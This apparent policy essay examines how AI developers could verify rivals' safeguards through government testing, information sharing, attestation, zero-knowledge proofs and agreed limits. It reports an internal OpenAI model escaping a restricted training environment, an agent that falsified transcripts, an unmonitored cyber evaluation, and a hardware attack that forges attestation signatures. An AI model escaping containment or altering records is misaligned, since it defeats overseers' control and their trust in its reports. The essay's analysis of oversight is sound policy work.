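Government institutes sometimes test closed models with the outside safeguards switched off. Competitors cannot do this, and they have no right to know what the institutes learn. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. In the European Union, developers that follow the AI Act's Code of Practice send the AI Office their full frameworks, but the Act binds the authorities to confidentiality.

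The US institute CAISI can publish detailed results on a Chinese model that anyone can download, because it doesn't need the developer's cooperation and has no confidential information to protect. It has to be much more careful with information that an American company shares in confidence. OpenAI can therefore learn more from the US government about which requests Z.ai's model refuses than about the internal controls at Anthropic or xAI.

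A government could avoid some of this by publishing only a conclusion, for example that a company's weight protection meets a certain RAND level. Competitors would learn what they needed without seeing how the protection worked. Someone would first have to decide who is qualified to make such a finding, and two California bills address this. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

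OpenAI endorsed both California bills on 9 September 2026, after the legislature had passed them but before Governor Gavin Newsom had decided whether to sign them. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that the company had not previously supported some of the bills on its list. OpenAI would still prefer a federal requirement, with common rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Rules like those in the California bills would make an assessor's report more believable, but they would not by themselves require a developer to give an assessor access.

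According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, they would need no invitation, and they could presumably stay long enough to notice if monitoring covered only some runs. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

If evaluators found that a company had left a dangerous model poorly protected, the government could do more useful things than tell its competitors. The draft would also let the government block dangerous models. Attackers couldn't switch to a model that never reached the market, so other companies would have little reason to relax their filters. Competitor-adjustment clauses are a response to weak enforcement, and better information helps the public more if it goes to a body that can make the careless company change.

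### Direct exchange between developers

Developers can also tell each other about their safeguards. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from attackers, and capabilities of concern. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement suits defense against a common attacker. If one company discovers a jailbreak that might work on everyone's models, every member benefits from hearing about it. To apply a competitor-adjustment clause, however, a company has to know what its rivals have failed to protect. The agreement does not require members to admit, for example, that they run some tests without monitoring. It also did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so it could not have helped OpenAI assess Grok 4 in July 2025.

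Competition law limits how far such exchanges can go. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Authorities are especially wary when competitors exchange plans about prices, output or new products, because cartels use such exchanges to check that no member is cheating. The problem is hard to avoid here because, as Green and Porter's model shows, the information that would let developers sustain strong safeguards together could also let them sustain high prices.

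Developers can share much of the information about their safeguards without creating antitrust problems. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A description of a new jailbreak is much like information on a cyber threat. But a developer that tells rivals its model will be ready in March and its filters need two more months of work also reveals when it plans to launch. An agreement among developers to delay their launches until those filters are ready restricts output, even if its purpose is safety.

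This makes a joint pause legally awkward. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be hard to reach. Companies would face less legal risk if a government asked for the pause or expressly permitted it.

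Sharing a company's security details with a rival also creates a security risk, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely and the rival might itself use the details to steal from the company. An independent assessor can reduce both this risk and the legal problem by examining the details and reporting only whether the company meets a standard, though developers would then need to trust the assessor instead of each other.

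### Technical proof that a safeguard is running

Some server chips can give evidence of what software they are running, through a technique called remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider who knows the fingerprint of an approved program can then check that the machine is running an unaltered copy. If the approved program sends out a model's answers only after a filter has cleared them, the signature shows that the filter was in place.

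Apple has used it on a large scale since 2024 in its Private Cloud Compute system. To protect privacy, an iPhone will send certain AI requests only to servers whose software matches a version that Apple has published for inspection. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype closer to what a safety assessor needs. The prototype ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, so the auditor did not need to see the developer's model and the developer did not need to see the test questions.

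A second approach uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, the company could prove that a certain filter had checked a certain request while keeping the filter secret. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced a zero-knowledge proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every message to a popular chatbot, but it might be fast enough for random checks, or for filters much smaller than the model they protect.

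A more basic weakness of the hardware method is that the developer being checked often controls the machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues (2025) attached a home-made device costing under $1,000 to the memory of current Intel and AMD servers and extracted the secret keys, which let them forge the chips' signatures. A company that did this to deceive an assessor would take a serious legal risk, but "rigorous" confirmation of a rival's safeguards arguably shouldn't depend on the rival's honesty.

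Even a perfect proof covers only the machines and programs that the developer submits. At OpenAI in July 2026, attestation could have produced genuine signatures showing that monitors were running on many large training runs, but no signature for the cyber evaluation that ran without monitors. To rule out such gaps, an assessor would need a reliable count of all the company's AI chips and some account of what each was doing. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI point to another gap, since proof that a monitor read a record is of little use if an agent had already altered it.

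Technical proof is therefore most promising for filters on a finished product, where each answer could come with evidence that a filter had checked it. Such proof is much less developed for a company's internal controls. It also can't show that a filter works well, so testers would still have to attack the approved version.

### OpenAI's September pause and its call for shared limits

During 2026, OpenAI slowed its work more than once without knowing whether its competitors would do the same. When it did so in August, Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. An outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was better protected than OpenAI or willing to accept more risk.

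OpenAI paused again in September, stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that developers have to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow equivalent standards.

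Supporters and opponents of competitor-adjustment clauses disagree about whether a developer will hold back when its rivals might not. The pause is relevant evidence because OpenAI did hold back, at least for a time. But OpenAI had just lost control of a model, which is a stronger reason to stop than a threshold in a policy. The risk was also mainly loss of control, and rivals' conduct matters least for that kind of risk.

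Altman and Brockman propose that all frontier labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

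OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure how close a model is to a limit, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward about a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and the log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores over time and expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' reasoning.

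The scores are not directly comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total negative log probability of 910, a model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,820 scores 0.50 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test on the same text.

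Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the proposal and publishing Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan calls this score an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, which a complete system would have to address. He also notes that the score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could presumably make a model much more dangerous through reinforcement learning without changing its score.

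Other reactions were mostly warm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing the data despite a real disadvantage to itself. He quotes Pachocki's admission that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic released its curve within two weeks, so one company's disclosure can prompt another's even without an agreement.

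However, the companies exchanged information about capabilities, not safeguards. This information could help OpenAI judge whether a rival's model is close to one of its thresholds, and help Anthropic judge whether it is in the lead. But Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

### Whether agreed standards would replace the clauses

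OpenAI's posts since September suggest that it wants more than a measure. Lehane writes that labs now largely set their own rules, and that public standards and independent verification should replace this system. He wants mandatory federal rules, and wants the industry to develop standards in the meantime, starting with monitoring. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supports independent auditors. Anthropic likewise thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's earlier call for an international watchdog.

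A shared standard with an independent checker would remove much of the vagueness in the existing clauses. OpenAI could interpret "comparable safeguards" as those that meet the standard, and count a checker's finding as rigorous confirmation. For Anthropic, the same findings could provide strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Google DeepMind's reviewers could consider these findings instead of relying on impressions.

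A standard doesn't settle what other developers may do when one fails to meet it. If the agreement has no penalty, competitor-adjustment clauses become a poor substitute, because relaxing safeguards leaves the public less protected. Outside checks could even make such relaxations more common. A developer may now hesitate to use its clause because it has little evidence about rivals' safeguards, but a published finding that one company had failed would give every developer with a similar clause solid evidence at once.

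Developers could avoid this by writing the consequences of failure into the agreement. A company that failed might have a fixed period to correct the problem, during which the others could not cite the failure to justify relaxing their own safeguards. If it still refused, the others could report it to regulators or stop sharing research with it, while keeping their safeguards in place. If developers insisted on the right to relax safeguards, they could at least limit this to filters against misuse, require that their protections stay clearly stronger than the rival's, and set a date for restoring the old filters.

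Legal penalties would go further. If a regulator can keep a poorly protected model off the market, companies under its authority have little reason to weaken their own safeguards to match it. Developers beyond the regulator's reach would remain a problem, particularly those that release downloadable models from other countries, and a clause like OpenAI's might still apply to their releases.
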